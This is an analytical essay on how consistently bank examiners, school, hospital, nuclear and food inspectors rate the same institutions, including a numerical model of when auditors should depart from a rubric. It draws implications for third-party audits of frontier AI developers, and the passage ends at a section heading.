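The rotation also shows that a simple comparison of agencies would have exaggerated their differences. In a wider sample of banks, Federal Reserve ratings were 0.19 worse than state ratings after adjusting for the banks' finances. When Agarwal and colleagues compared each bank with itself and adjusted for the date, the gap fell to 0.10. The OCC's apparent gap of 0.13 disappeared, although the estimate from this second comparison is very imprecise.

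There are two reasons to think the rotation understates disagreement. First, some banks seem to have prepared for federal examinations. Their reported profits, expenses and bad loans began to shift in the two quarters before the examiners arrived, which should have narrowed the gap in ratings. Second, the figure of 0.095 captures only level noise, so it leaves out disagreements about individual banks that cancel out on average.

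### Why state examiners were more lenient

Federal examiners were stricter than state examiners in most states, but the size of the gap varied widely. Agarwal and colleagues used this variation to test three explanations for the gap.

The best-supported explanation for the gap between state and federal ratings is that state supervisors care more about the local economy. The gap was about 50% wider when a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, and about 20% wider when house price growth was one standard deviation lower. A harsh rating can lead to a closure or a merger with an out-of-state bank, and either can reduce local jobs and lending. State officials have more reason to worry about this than federal officials do.

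Resources seem to matter too, though the evidence is weaker. States that spent more of their budget on training, or had more examiners with over five years of experience, gave ratings somewhat closer to the federal ones. The number of examiners per bank and the total budget made no clear difference.

Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the "revolving door" theory of corruption, which holds that examiners go easy on banks because they hope to work for them later. States whose examiners more often moved to jobs in finance were less lenient, perhaps because those examiners were more skilled.

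Fees are harder to rule out. States fund bank supervision by charging banks in proportion to their assets, while the Federal Reserve and the FDIC receive nothing for an examination. State leniency was about 30% greater for banks one standard deviation larger, as one would expect if fees influenced ratings. But large banks also employ more people and are more complicated to examine, so the result also fits the other explanations.

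### The state supervisors' objection

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), which represents the officials who charter and regulate state banks, rejected the research soon after its first version appeared. In a letter to the researchers, CSBS (2012) argued that they had misunderstood how examinations work. State and federal examiners often visit a bank together. On a joint examination, the lead agency manages the process and completes the report, but both agencies settle the rating. If they can't agree, each may issue its own, though this is rare. Even when one agency examines alone, the other usually learns of the findings and may join the meetings with the bank's directors, especially when a downgrade is likely.

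Esther George, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, told the journalist Rehm that state and federal examinations differed only in who signed the report and who talked to the banker (*Are State Regulators Too Lax?*). If she is right, assigning each rating to one agency is partly arbitrary.

The objection is right about the process, but shared ratings would normally hide a difference in severity rather than create one. Suppose the two agencies set the rating together in 30% of examinations, so that the name on the report makes no difference in those cases. The average gap would then be 70% of the gap in separate examinations, and a measured gap of 0.095 would imply a gap of about 0.136 when the agencies work alone. Agarwal and colleagues also report that their results did not change when they left out the larger FDIC-supervised banks, which state and FDIC examiners visit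 jointly.

Joint work could produce a false gap only if the agency named on the report depended on the bank's condition. For example, a state examiner might notice that a bank was slipping and call in the FDIC, which would then lead the examination and sign the downgrade. The FDIC would end up signing more downgrades even if both agencies were equally strict. There is some reason to take this possibility seriously, because *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) found that failing banks were more likely to face federal supervisors. Tomy (2026), who reviewed the paper at a conference, notes that the rotation stops for troubled banks.

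However, the sample included only banks with a 1 or 2 at their last examination, so the switch would have had to happen before any official sign of trouble. Most turns also lasted between four and eight quarters, close to what the rules prescribe, and leaving out the unusually short or long ones made no difference. These checks could still miss early warnings passed between colleagues. Such warnings might explain part of the gap, but they would have to be very common to explain all of it.

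Joint work may distort comparisons between states more than it distorts the national average. Rezende (2011), in *How Do Joint Supervisors Examine Financial Institutions?*, found that states with larger budgets examined more banks independently, and that federal supervisors coordinated with states to support those with fewer resources. If poorly funded states got more help from federal examiners, their ratings would be closer to federal ratings than if they had worked alone. The study could then have underestimated how much a lack of resources contributes to leniency.

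CSBS also objected that a bank's condition can change between examinations, and that regulators sometimes change ratings without a visit, as they often did during the financial crisis. Amit Seru, one of the researchers, replied to Rehm that there was no clear reason for such changes to push the results in only one direction over 15 years. This answers the timing objection well, because rating changes between visits could make it unclear which agency was responsible for a downgrade, but would produce a lasting gap only if they happened mostly during one agency's turn.

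A separate test supports the main finding. Before the rotation, state and federal agencies supervised many state-chartered banks at the same time. Agarwal and colleagues compared these banks with similar national banks and savings institutions, whose supervision did not change, over the two years before and after the rotation began. The rotating banks' ratings improved by 0.08 relative to the others, as one would expect if strict examiners had started to visit only half the time. The test assumes that the stricter agency's view prevailed when both were present, which is plausible but not certain.

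### What changed between versions

Some of the supervisors' objections were sound. The first version of the study, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012), suggested that "regulatory capture" could explain some of the leniency, meaning that state supervisors had come to serve the banks they oversaw. CSBS called this insulting and unsubstantiated. Seru conceded to Rehm that the evidence on examiners protecting their budgets wasn't conclusive, and the published abstract reports no support for self-interest as an explanation.

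The finding that states partly reverse federal downgrades also changed. The 2012 version said state examiners did not appear to overturn federal decisions systematically, while later versions said they counteracted those decisions to some degree. CSBS pointed out that 86% of the observations in the supporting table came from banks that alternated between a state and the FDIC. It also pointed out that in the first version the FDIC was more likely than the states both to downgrade and to upgrade. In the 2013 figures, the FDIC made slightly fewer upgrades than the states.

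The difference in downgrades is the more reliable result because the figures for downgrades were steadier from year to year. In the figures Rehm reported in 2012, the Federal Reserve made 76% of the downgrades at its banks and the FDIC made 65% at its own. A year later, the shares were 73% and 60%.

A replication by someone outside the Federal Reserve would still be useful. Two of the four researchers worked at Reserve Banks when the first version appeared, and California's banking commissioner complained of bias. Seru said that the Federal Reserve had not influenced the paper and that the work required colleagues with access to confidential ratings. CSBS, which lacked that access, said it could not challenge the statistics. Outsiders could have the same trouble checking AI audits if only the auditors and the developers can see the grades.

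### Is the harsher rating the right one?

CSBS's most important objection may be that a harsher rating isn't necessarily more correct. In its letter, CSBS wrote that bank supervision is "as much about art as it is about science". Local examiners may know why a bank that looks weak from Washington is sound. A later downgrade also doesn't prove that the earlier rating was wrong, since the bank may have changed.

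Agarwal and colleagues found that the gap between federal and state bank ratings was about 40% wider in states whose bank failure rate was one standard deviation higher. They suggest that lenient ratings delay corrective action, but acknowledge that the association doesn't prove this.

The link with failures also weakened when the regression included several measures of distress together, with the coefficient falling from 0.037 to 0.001. The share of problem banks remained important, but a bank's rating determines whether it counts as a problem bank. If federal examiners are unusually harsh in one state, that state will tend to have more problem banks even if its banks are no weaker than those elsewhere.

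Later evidence makes failures even harder to interpret. Correia and colleagues studied banks whose place in the rotation happened to give them a stricter supervisor early in the 2008 financial crisis. Supervisors soon became so busy that they concentrated on banks they had already identified as troubled, and an early strict examination therefore led to closer scrutiny throughout the crisis. These banks were 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail, a large effect given that only 3.4% of the banks in the main sample failed.

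One study associates lenient supervision with more failures, and the other finds that strict supervision causes more of them. Both can be true, because years of leniency may let a bank take on bad loans, while a strict supervisor in a crisis forces the bank to admit its losses and then closes it. In the United States, a bank usually fails because supervisors decide to close it, so the failure is partly a result of the rating and can't independently check it. AI auditors may face the reverse problem, because if a harsh grade persuades a developer to delay a model, nobody will find out whether the model would have caused harm.

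According to Correia and colleagues, among banks that failed, those under strict supervision closed about a year sooner and cost the deposit insurance fund less. But strict supervision also reduced lending, bank employment and the number of branches. Tomy concludes that neither this study nor a second recent one on examiners' discretion can establish how strict supervisors should be. The case for consistency holds at any level of strictness, because a bank's survival shouldn't depend on whose turn it was to examine it in 2008.

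Some people defend the inconsistency. A policy brief from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, mentions the idea that state and federal supervisors act as "good cop" and "bad cop", with strict federal oversight helping state examiners gather information. CSBS similarly sees a productive tension between them. Agarwal and colleagues doubt that this happens, since state examiners were most lenient in bad economic times, when banks most needed a thorough examination. Still, two auditors with different strengths can learn more together than two who think alike. The problem arises when readers compare their grades as if the same person had given both.

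### Differences between federal agencies and between individuals

Federal regulators also differ in their judgements. In November 2008, as the federal government was preparing to rescue Citigroup, the OCC rated the bank's liquidity a 3. FDIC chair Sheila Bair asked how that could be right when the OCC was close to having to shut Citigroup's national banks for lack of funding. According to the minutes quoted by CSBS, the head of the OCC replied that the agency had anticipated the rescue when it set the rating. Bair said that the FDIC did not rate liquidity that way.

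The two agencies used the same scale and had roughly the same facts, but they disagreed about whether to rate the bank as it was or as it would be after the rescue. AI auditors could easily face the same question, for instance when a developer has found a serious flaw and promises to fix it before launch. A rubric's creators could settle it in one sentence if they anticipated it.

Individual examiners also rate differently. A 2024 study by Agarwal and others, cited by Correia and colleagues, found that CAMELS ratings depend partly on the lead examiner's discretion. Beyhaghi and others attribute 20% to 30% of the variation in ratings to an "examiner-specific effect", though Tomy objects that this estimate also includes random noise and anything missing from their model.

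Even when examiners notice the same problem, they may not act on it the same way. CSBS says that inspectors general, the federal agencies' internal watchdogs, reviewed many failed banks and concluded that examiners had identified the risks reasonably well, but that regulators had not always pushed hard enough for the banks to fix them. Comparing ratings alone would miss this kind of inconsistency.

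### How AI auditors differ from bank examiners

A shared written scale did not prevent lasting differences in severity between institutions with different incentives. It may have reduced them, but the rotation can't show by how much, because no examiners rated the same banks without the scale.

Bank examiners have several advantages over AI auditors in producing consistent ratings. They have legal authority over the bank and can demand changes, while an AI auditor often depends on the developer for access. New examiners can train alongside experienced ones, but few people have ever audited a frontier developer. Examiners can also study decades of bank failures to learn which warning signs matter, whereas AI auditors have only a few serious incidents to learn from.

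Payment is probably the most important difference between bank examiners and AI auditors. A bank does not negotiate a fee with its examiners, and to get different ones it has to change its charter or move. Some banks may do so, since Agarwal and colleagues found that more new banks appeared in states with more lenient supervisors. An AI developer can usually hire a different auditor the next year. If local unemployment can influence a public official's ratings, the prospect of losing a client could influence a private auditor's ratings at least as much.

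Other differences might make AI audits more consistent than bank examinations. An auditor who works for clients across the country has less reason to protect one local economy. A rubric for safety audits could also be more specific than CAMELS, which leaves the composite rating to the examiner's judgement.

But a gap between AI auditors would be much harder to detect. Suppose two audit firms took turns auditing six developers every year for ten years, using a scale like CAMELS, and each developer's grades varied as much over time as a bank's do. The difference in severity estimated from the 60 audits would have a margin of error of about ±0.16. A gap as large as the one between federal and state bank examiners could therefore go unnoticed for the decade.

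## What happens when two inspectors examine the same site

When two inspectors visit a site on the same day, they see it in the same condition, so any difference in their conclusions must come from the inspectors or from what each happened to look at. By contrast, state and federal examiners who take turns at a bank see it a year or more apart, so researchers need thousands of examinations to separate the examiner's severity from changes in the bank.

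Published tests of this kind are rare because they cost twice as much as a normal visit and burden the people being inspected. The closest ones come from English schools, English hospitals, American nuclear plants and restaurants around Seattle. Pairs of inspectors visited real sites only in the school and restaurant studies.

### Paired inspections of English schools

Ofsted, the schools inspectorate for England, ran its test after critics complained that it had never shown its judgements to be consistent. *Do two inspectors inspecting the same school make consistent decisions?* (2017) covers "short inspections", one-day visits to schools rated "good" at their last inspection. The inspector chooses between three decisions rather than grading the school again: the school is still good, it may have become outstanding, or the inspector needs more evidence that it is still good. Either of the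 last two leads to a full inspection within 48 hours.

Each school in the study received two inspectors on the same day. One led the real inspection, while the other gathered evidence separately and gave the lead priority whenever both wanted to watch the same lesson or interview the same person. They were meant to share only the opening meeting with the headteacher, where the lead did the talking. Each then emailed a decision to Ofsted's regional office before they could discuss their findings.

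The two inspectors agreed on 22 of 24 schools, or 92%. Both thought the school was still good in 13 cases, wanted more evidence in eight, and thought it might be outstanding in one. Ofsted reports a weighted kappa of 0.795, and the unweighted kappa works out at 0.85, so the pairs agreed much more often than chance would predict.

In one of the two disagreements, the lead inspector wanted a full inspection because the school might be outstanding, while the second wanted one because it might no longer be good. They had sat in the same meeting and formed opposite views of the school's leaders. If Ofsted had recorded only whether each inspector wanted a full inspection, this pair would have counted as agreeing. At the other school, the lead toured the classrooms with the headteacher and interviewed the chair of governors, while the second inspector had access only to less senior people. That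 pair may have disagreed only because of this difference.

The sample is small. Ofsted had planned to test about 80 schools, enough to estimate agreement to within ten percentage points. It arranged 54 visits, but eight headteachers opted out, regional offices cancelled 17 visits, often for lack of staff, and three schools turned out to be too large. Ofsted then excluded two of the remaining 26. With 24 schools, the true rate of agreement could plausibly lie between about 74% and 98%. All were primary schools with 250 to 500 pupils, and Ofsted used only its permanent inspectors. According to a critique in Tes, a British education magazine, schools worry more about the inspectors Ofsted hires on contract.

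### Did the school inspectors behave as usual?

The inspectors knew that Ofsted would compare their decisions, and some broke the rules on working apart. At one of the four visits that observers attended, the two inspectors carried out activities together and discussed their decision before either had recorded it. Inspectors at two other schools described smaller breaches, such as a joint interview with the governors. Without these three schools, the inspectors agreed at 19 of 21, or 90%, so the known breaches don't explain the result. Undetected breaches might explain part of it, because most visits had no observer.

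The inspectors also noted their provisional view up to three times during the day. In the 20 schools where both inspectors wrote the first note, 15 pairs agreed at that point and 18 agreed by the end of the day. Ofsted thinks they converged because each had seen several kinds of evidence by then. That seems likely, but pairs who influenced each other would also have converged.

Knowing that a colleague was judging the same school may have made inspectors more cautious, since it gave them a reason to ask for more evidence when in doubt. However, the pairs were probably not much harsher than usual. In the test, 71% of schools eventually stayed "good", compared with 73% of all primary and secondary schools that had a short inspection that year.

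The main limitation of the result is that the inspectors' decision was so narrow. They started from the assumption that the school was good, and could ask for a full inspection if they were unsure. An AI auditor who has to give a grade cannot defer the decision like this. Ofsted has since replaced its single overall grade with report cards that grade several areas separately, and two inspectors could easily agree that a school is still good while disagreeing about most of those areas. Terry Pearson, who wrote a critique of the 2017 test, said that a 2019 Ofsted test had produced much worse results, though he said this in a reader's comment at Schools Week, which is weak evidence.

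Ofsted accepted in *The nuance of reliability studies* (2019) that yes-or-no questions might raise agreement further, but argued that most people would consider them a poor way to judge education.

### Hospital inspectors and ten written cases

The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health care in England, sends teams to inspect hospitals and rate their services as outstanding, good, requires improvement or inadequate in five domains: safety, effectiveness, caring, responsiveness and leadership. Boyd, Addicott and colleagues (2016), in *Are inspectors' assessments reliable?*, gave 286 inspectors the same ten short extracts from past inspection reports and asked them to assign each extract a domain and a rating.

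Boyd and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but can handle many raters. Alpha was 0.79 for ratings and only 0.34 for domains, so the inspectors mostly agreed on how good or bad something was, but not on which criterion it counted towards. One inspector pointed out, for example, that a lack of translators makes care less safe, but that providing them also responds to patients' needs. AI auditors could disagree in the same way. If staff can switch off a safeguard without approval, one auditor might lower the grade for security and another the grade for management. Their grades on both criteria would then differ, although they had found the same flaw and thought it equally serious.

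Even for ratings, agreement depended heavily on the extract. For one extract, 93% of inspectors chose "good". For another, 51% chose "requires improvement" and 48% chose "good".

Boyd and colleagues also report that groups of five would agree more than individuals, with an alpha of 0.85 for ratings and 0.55 for domains. They formed these groups on a computer by taking the majority vote of individual answers. No groups met to discuss the extracts, so the figures don't show the effect of discussion.

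Voting makes agreement more likely when most inspectors favour the same rating. Suppose 70% of inspectors would rate a case "good" and 30% "requires improvement". Two inspectors picked at random would agree 58% of the time, while two panels of five would agree 73% of the time. But when inspectors are almost evenly split, as they were on the second extract, two panels would agree only about half the time.

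The researchers also watched real teams at work. Some inspectors challenged each other productively in discussion, but in other teams there was too little time, a few people did most of the talking, or the two sides moved further apart.

CQC policy was to rate a service on its current quality, not on recent efforts to improve it. The interviews showed that some inspectors thought this counterproductive and gave credit for the efforts anyway. One team argued over a department that had had three "never events" (serious incidents that proper precautions should prevent) in six months. A member asked how anyone could call it good, and a colleague replied that its response was the best he had ever seen. Two US bank regulators had disagreed on much the same point over Citigroup. The CQC had settled the point in its policy, so giving credit for the efforts was close to an undisclosed departure, because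 a reader of the final rating couldn't tell which inspectors had followed the policy.

The study's main weakness is that the extracts were short and lacked context. Real inspectors collect their own evidence over several days, which gives them more information but also more ways to differ. The CQC was also still piloting the system.

### Minor findings at American nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) oversees American reactors through four regional offices that apply the same rules. In *Nuclear Power* (2013), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared how many problems each office recorded between 2000 and 2012.

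| Region | Minor findings per reactor | Minor findings per 1,000 inspection hours | Serious findings per reactor | Reactors whose owner or manager runs several plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northeast | 96.8 | 4.5 | 2.1 | 62% |
| Southeast | 57.1 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 94% |
| Midwest | 131.2 | 6.2 | 3.9 | 71% |
| West | 153.6 | 8.1 | 2.2 | 24% |

The western office recorded 2.7 times as many minor findings per reactor as the southeastern one. These are regional totals, not paired visits, so the western plants might have had more problems. NRC officials suggested several reasons for the gap, and GAO checked those it could. One was that older reactors might have more minor faults, but the western reactors were the youngest on average. The western office also spent slightly more hours on each reactor, but the difference was far too small to explain the gap.

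The last column of the table fits the officials' explanations better. A company with several plants often responds to a finding at one by fixing the same problem at the others, and the Southeast had the most plants belonging to such companies. GAO could not say how much of the gap this explained. But the West and the Southeast recorded almost the same number of serious findings per reactor, which would be surprising if the western plants were much worse run.

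The NRC then tested this more directly by giving staff from headquarters and all four regions the same problems to classify, according to GAO's follow-up. NRC's *Improving Our Aim for Consistent Reactor Oversight* (2015) reports that the regions applied the guidance differently. Differences in training may have contributed, but inspectors' experience did not seem to matter. The exercise confirmed that part of the gap came from the inspectors, though neither account estimates how much.

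Vague wording was one of the problems and has been hard to fix. A document filed with the NRC in 2025 says the guidance still uses undefined phrases, such as "potential to lead to a more significant safety concern". Staff with similar training and experience still interpret these phrases differently.

NRC officials told GAO that serious findings are more consistent because they get much more review. Headquarters staff join the discussion, and the head of enforcement or a deputy must approve any penalty. Their explanation is plausible, but the officials were describing their own system, and serious problems may also be easier to recognise.

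### Peer review among food inspectors in King County

*Does Peer Review Work?* (2017), by the Stanford law professor Daniel Ho, reports a randomised trial of whether working in pairs changes how inspectors judge when they are alone. Ho ran the trial with the health department for Seattle and the rest of King County, Washington. Becky Elias, who managed the department's food programme, helped to design it. The department inspects about 11,000 establishments, according to Elias and Ho in *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work*.

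Half of the food safety inspectors, chosen at random, took part in peer review, and the other half served as a control group. Ho and Elias report that each participant spent one day a week for 16 weeks with a randomly selected colleague. They visited premises together and took turns running the inspection, but each filled in a separate form. Afterwards they compared the forms and discussed any differences. The programme also included weekly group meetings, which Ho calls "huddles".

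The random choice of participants matters because volunteers might already have been more careful than their colleagues. Random pairing also stopped inspectors from choosing friends who judged sites the way they did, so strict inspectors were more likely to be paired with lenient ones.

The pairs of food inspectors disagreed nearly 60% of the time when looking at the same kitchens. *Two heads are better than one* (2016), a post on the health department's blog, Public Health Insider, reports the same figure. This rate isn't directly comparable to the 8% disagreement among school inspectors, because each school inspector made one decision, whereas a food inspector checks for many possible violations. If the 60% counts every visit on which the two forms differed at all, the inspectors may have agreed on nearly every item. With 50 items on a form and 98% agreement on each, two inspectors would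 differ on at least one item in about 64% of visits.

According to Stanford Law School, inspectors disagreed partly about how large a risk was and partly about what the health code meant. The county used the results to identify the violations that confused inspectors most, then trained staff on them. This is a useful by-product of paired visits, since a department that sees only one form per restaurant can't tell which parts of its code are unclear.

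Ho then used more than 28,000 ordinary inspections to compare how the two groups behaved when working alone. Peer review increased the number of violations that inspectors detected and scored by 17% to 19%, even with no second inspector present. According to Stanford Law School, most of the increase came from inspectors who had been reluctant to cite violations.

That would also explain how peer review could make inspectors more consistent. Suppose three inspectors cite an average of two, four and six violations per visit. If the most lenient one starts citing four, the total rises by 17% and the variance of the three averages falls by two-thirds. This reduces level noise, but not necessarily pattern noise, such as one inspector worrying more about refrigeration and another about hand washing.

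Ho is more cautious about consistency than about the number of violations, and says only that variation between inspectors appeared to fall. This caution is reasonable because, although thousands of inspections give a good estimate of each inspector's average, an estimate of the spread between inspectors depends on the number of inspectors, and one county department has far fewer inspectors than inspections.

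The trial also can't show which part of the program produced the effect, because participants made joint visits, discussed their differences and attended the huddles. Colleagues in the control group may have picked up some of the new habits, which would make the true effect larger than the measured one. Participants knew they were in a trial, which may have changed how they behaved, though they would have had trouble keeping that up over thousands of solo visits across several months.

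*Improving the Reliability of Food Safety Disclosure* reports that inspectors in King County were much more consistent about critical violations than about lesser ones. This resembles the pattern at nuclear plants. AI auditors might likewise agree on the problems that matter most, but this isn't safe to assume, because in the bank examinations the gap between agencies was widest for the most serious downgrades.

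The same study describes how the county dealt with the remaining differences when it began to grade restaurants in 2017. The county combined the results of several inspections and adjusted the scores within each inspector's area, so that restaurants with a strict inspector would not be put at a disadvantage. This works if average cleanliness is about the same in every area.

### Which practices raised agreement?

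Having inspectors score separately and then discuss their scores has the best support, because the King County trial had a random control group. Scoring separately first also leaves a record of how far apart the inspectors were, which a team doesn't have if it discusses everything together. The CQC teams show that discussion can fail if there is too little time or if the most confident people dominate.

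There is less evidence that joint visits alone improve agreement. The school inspectors agreed very often, but Ofsted had no comparison group, so they might have agreed just as often under another arrangement.

The evidence for sharper grade descriptions is mixed. Ofsted credits its detailed descriptions with reducing subjectivity, but did not test this. The NRC's trouble with undefined terms suggests that definitions matter. But Boyd and colleagues cite research in which Dutch inspectors interpreted criteria very differently whether the rubric was loosely or highly structured. They also cite research showing that nursing home inspectors agreed more often in Australia than in the United States, and suggest that a few broad standards may work better than many detailed ones. Inspectors can keep a short list in mind throughout a visit and discuss whether they have enough evidence for each item.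 Rubric writers should therefore probably define unclear terms before adding more criteria.

AI auditors would find it hard to copy the King County programme directly. A food inspector can practise on several kitchens in a day, but there are only a few frontier developers, and rival audit firms may not be allowed to share what they see. Auditors could still practise by separately scoring the framework passages that SaferAI published and then discussing where their scores differed.

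None of these studies measured inspectors' accuracy against an independent answer. Ofsted says full inspections act as a safeguard when a short one is inconclusive, but Ofsted also carries out the full inspection and builds on evidence from the short one. The NRC came closest by asking staff to classify problems correctly under its own guidance, though the guidance could be wrong about which problems are dangerous. In King County, the extra violations may have been real hazards that lenient inspectors used to overlook, or trivial faults they had sensibly let pass. To find out, researchers would need data on an outcome such as food poisoning, which is rare at any one restaurant and hard to trace to its source.

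## Whether departures add information or only disagreement

An auditor who departs from a rubric may have noticed something important that it leaves out, or may just disagree with other auditors. The extra violations that food inspectors cited in King County raise the same doubt.

Someone who cares mainly about comparability could argue for a ban like this:

1. Auditors differ in their judgement.
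2. If auditors may depart from the rubric, those differences affect the grades.
3. Readers can't compare grades that depend on who did the audit.
4. Regulators should therefore forbid departures.

The evidence from banks, restaurants and AI assessments supports the first premise. The second is also true, though auditors would still use judgement within the rubric under a ban. The third is too strong, because if auditors typically differ by five points, a reader can safely say that a developer with 80 points did better than one with 40.

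The argument also depends on the unstated premise that auditors' judgement adds no information that the rubric lacks. If it does add some, banning departures from the rubric makes grades more consistent but less accurate, and the ban is worthwhile only if the gain in consistency outweighs the loss of accuracy.

### A model of limited departures

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose the score a developer deserves has two parts. The rubric covers the first part perfectly, and all auditors grade it identically. The second part is a factor the rubric misses, such as whether managers listen to engineers who report safety problems. This factor should raise some developers' scores and lower others', with an average effect of zero and a standard deviation of 8 points (a variance of 64). Each auditor judges the factor with an error that has a standard deviation of 6 points (a variance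 of 36) and is independent of other auditors' errors.

If auditors ignore the factor, they agree completely, but their scores have an error variance of 64. If each auditor adds their full estimate of it, the error variance falls to 36, but the difference between two auditors' scores for the same developer has a variance of 36 + 36 = 72.

Auditors can do better by adding only part of what they see. An auditor who wants to deduct 10 points should expect some of those points to be a mistake. If auditors multiply each adjustment by a weight *w*, then:

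error variance = (1 − w)² × 64 + w² × 36

variance of the difference between two auditors = w² × 72

The error is smallest when w = 64 / (64 + 36) = 0.64, so the auditor should deduct 6.4 points instead of 10.

| Departures | Weight | Error variance | Typical error | Variance of the difference between auditors | Typical difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 64 | 8 points | 0 | 0 points |
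| Limited | 0.64 | 23 | 4.8 points | 29.5 | 5.4 points |
| Full | 1 | 36 | 6 points | 72 | 8.5 points |

Limited departures are more accurate than either extreme, and they cause much less disagreement than full departures. A ban still produces the most agreement.

But readers often want to know which of two developers is safer, and the ban does worst for that purpose. Suppose the developers have different auditors, and the missing factor at one is unrelated to the missing factor at the other. The error in the gap between their scores then has a variance of 128 with a ban, 72 with full departures and 46 with limited ones, in each case twice the variance of the error in a single score. Under the ban, any gap between the scores reflects a difference between the developers, so the audits are comparable in the usual sense, but the scores omit part of the difference that readers care about.

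### When departures do harm

These results depend on how accurately auditors judge the missing factor. If the error variance of their judgments is 144 instead of 36, departing fully from the rubric gives scores an error variance of 144, compared with 64 for not departing at all. The best weight on their judgments falls to about 0.31, which gives an error variance of 44. Auditors who overrated their accuracy and kept using 0.64 would have an error variance of 67, slightly worse than if they had not departed, even though their judgments contained real information.

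Auditors might also make the same mistakes. Suppose three-quarters of the error variance, 27 out of 36, comes from misjudgements that all auditors share about a developer, perhaps because they use the same AI tools. The scores are as inaccurate as before, but with full departures the variance of the difference between two auditors' scores drops from 72 to 18. Readers might conclude that the auditors had become more reliable.

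A constant bias is even harder to detect. Suppose every auditor overestimates the missing factor by 10 points, which could happen if auditors want developers to hire them again. With a weight of 0.64, this raises every score by 6.4 points, and the average squared error rises from 23 to 64, the same as under a ban. Auditors would disagree no more than before. The bias would not change the ranking of developers, but too many would pass a fixed threshold.

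If two auditors examined the same developer, comparing their results would reveal only the errors they don't share. To learn how much the rubric misses, or whether all the auditors are biased, a regulator would need data on later outcomes. Bank supervisors have at least some data of this kind.

### What bank examiners add to the figures

*Bank Supervision as Information Production* (Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) covers 25,245 examinations of 2,593 American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, between 2005 and 2023. The Federal Reserve alone rates these companies, so differences between agencies don't affect the results. Its examiners use the same five-point scale as CAMELS and also form the composite rating by judgement.

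The researchers built a formula to predict each rating from the company's size, capital, profits, loans, securities and previous rating, adding more financial or stock market data where they had it. They then rounded the prediction to a whole grade and subtracted it from the examiner's actual rating. The average absolute deviation was 0.219 of a grade, so the examiner and the formula gave different grades in at most 22% of examinations.

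Beyhaghi and colleagues say the formula explains 70% to 80% of the variation in ratings, although the main linear models explain 68% to 73%. They describe the inputs as observable, but one of them, the previous rating, is confidential and is itself an examiner's judgement. A company whose last rating was one grade worse has a predicted rating 0.68 of a grade worse. The public figures alone would presumably explain less. Because the formula includes the previous rating, its prediction already contains some of what earlier examiners learned.

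Examiners had no duty to follow this formula, so a deviation from it isn't a departure from a rubric. But the deviations do give some idea of what judgement adds to the written record. If they were only a matter of taste, they should be about the same size everywhere. In fact, they were smaller where examiners had less private information:

| Situation | Reduction in the average deviation | As a share of the average |
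|---|---|---|
| The examiner's office is at least 50 miles away | 0.033 | 15% |
| The examiner works off-site | 0.027 | 12% |
| The company's shares trade publicly | 0.042 | About 20% |

Working off-site made the most difference for privately held companies, about which outsiders know least. Among companies that had changed examiners, the effect of distance remained, but the effect of working off-site weakened. One worry is that supervisors might send examiners on-site when they already suspect trouble. The researchers found no sign of this, because the type of a company's previous examination did not predict the current deviation.

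This is decent evidence that access changes ratings, but it doesn't establish that it improves them. An examiner who spends a week with a bank's managers may learn how they really run the bank, or may come to like them, and either would move the rating away from the formula.

Later outcomes only partly help to show whether departures add information. When examiners gave a rating one grade tougher than predicted, the company's assets were 5.9% lower the following year and its capital was slightly higher. Beyhaghi and colleagues found almost the same result after allowing for each examiner's usual severity, and concluded that the ratings contained information. But a company with a harsh rating has good reason to shrink and build up capital even if the rating was a mistake.

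Lenient ratings offer a better test. If examiners were lenient because they knew a company was sounder than its figures suggested, that company should later have had fewer bad loans. Instead, companies rated one grade more leniently than predicted later had slightly more bad loans, by 0.1 percentage points of assets compared with an average of 1.3%. Beyhaghi and colleagues think leniency may have allowed risks to build up. That is plausible, but even if it is wrong, the result doesn't support the idea that lenient examiners had private information that the companies were sound.

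Some of the deviations clearly came from the examiners. An examiner who had been one grade tougher than the formula at other companies was about a quarter of a grade tougher at the next one. Severity also changed over time: the average rating was 0.28 of a grade more lenient than predicted during the 2007–2009 financial crisis, 0.08 tougher in 2014, and somewhat lenient again in the years before several banks failed in 2023. This resembles the shared bias in the model, since examiners who all become lenient together will still agree with one another. The pattern might partly come from applying one formula to nineteen very different years, but the effect of distance, at least, was stable throughout.

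### Experts who override formulas

Psychologists have been comparing experts with formulas since the 1950s, and their results are generally unfavourable to expert judgement. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies of predictions such as whether a student would succeed or a prisoner would reoffend. Simple statistical formulas did at least as well as the experts in almost all of them. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reached the same conclusion from nearly 100 studies in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989).

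Most of these studies compare experts with a formula, but departing from an advisory rubric is closer to seeing the formula's answer and overruling it. Dawes and colleagues describe one study of this kind, in which clinicians used test results to identify patients with progressive brain dysfunction. The formula was right in 83% of new cases. Experienced clinicians were right in 58% of cases without the formula and 75% when they could see its answer. They would have done better still if they had never overruled it.

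Meehl accepted that experts should sometimes override a formula. In his example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema this week, but a psychologist knows he has just broken his leg. However, experts tend to treat ordinary details of a case as if they were decisive exceptions like this one. In terms of the model, they give their own impressions too much weight.

The experts in these studies often had only the information that the formula used, whereas an auditor inside a company sees things no rubric could list. This is a fair reason to doubt that the findings apply to auditors, but Dawes and colleagues found that extra information often did nothing to close the gap between the experts and the formula. Bank examiners may therefore learn a great deal on-site and still use it badly.

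The second argument is weaker than it sounds. Researchers did usually fit their formulas to past cases with known outcomes, and the weights in a safety rubric are educated guesses, but Dawes reported in 1979 that even formulas with equal weights often predicted better than experts. Someone still had to choose relevant variables and know whether each was a good or a bad sign. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing what to look at but bad at combining it into one judgement.

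If that is right, some departures deserve more trust than others. An auditor who adds and grades a criterion for a new danger, then uses the composite rule to calculate the rating, is mostly choosing what to look at. An auditor who overrides the composite rating is relying on the skill that experts seem to lack. A rubric could reasonably make it easy to add a criterion and hard to override the composite rating. Rubrics for AI safety will also go out of date quickly, so auditors will probably find more genuine "broken-leg" cases, in which a fact the rubric omits justifies departing from it, than clinicians did.

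### The proposal to revise CAMELS

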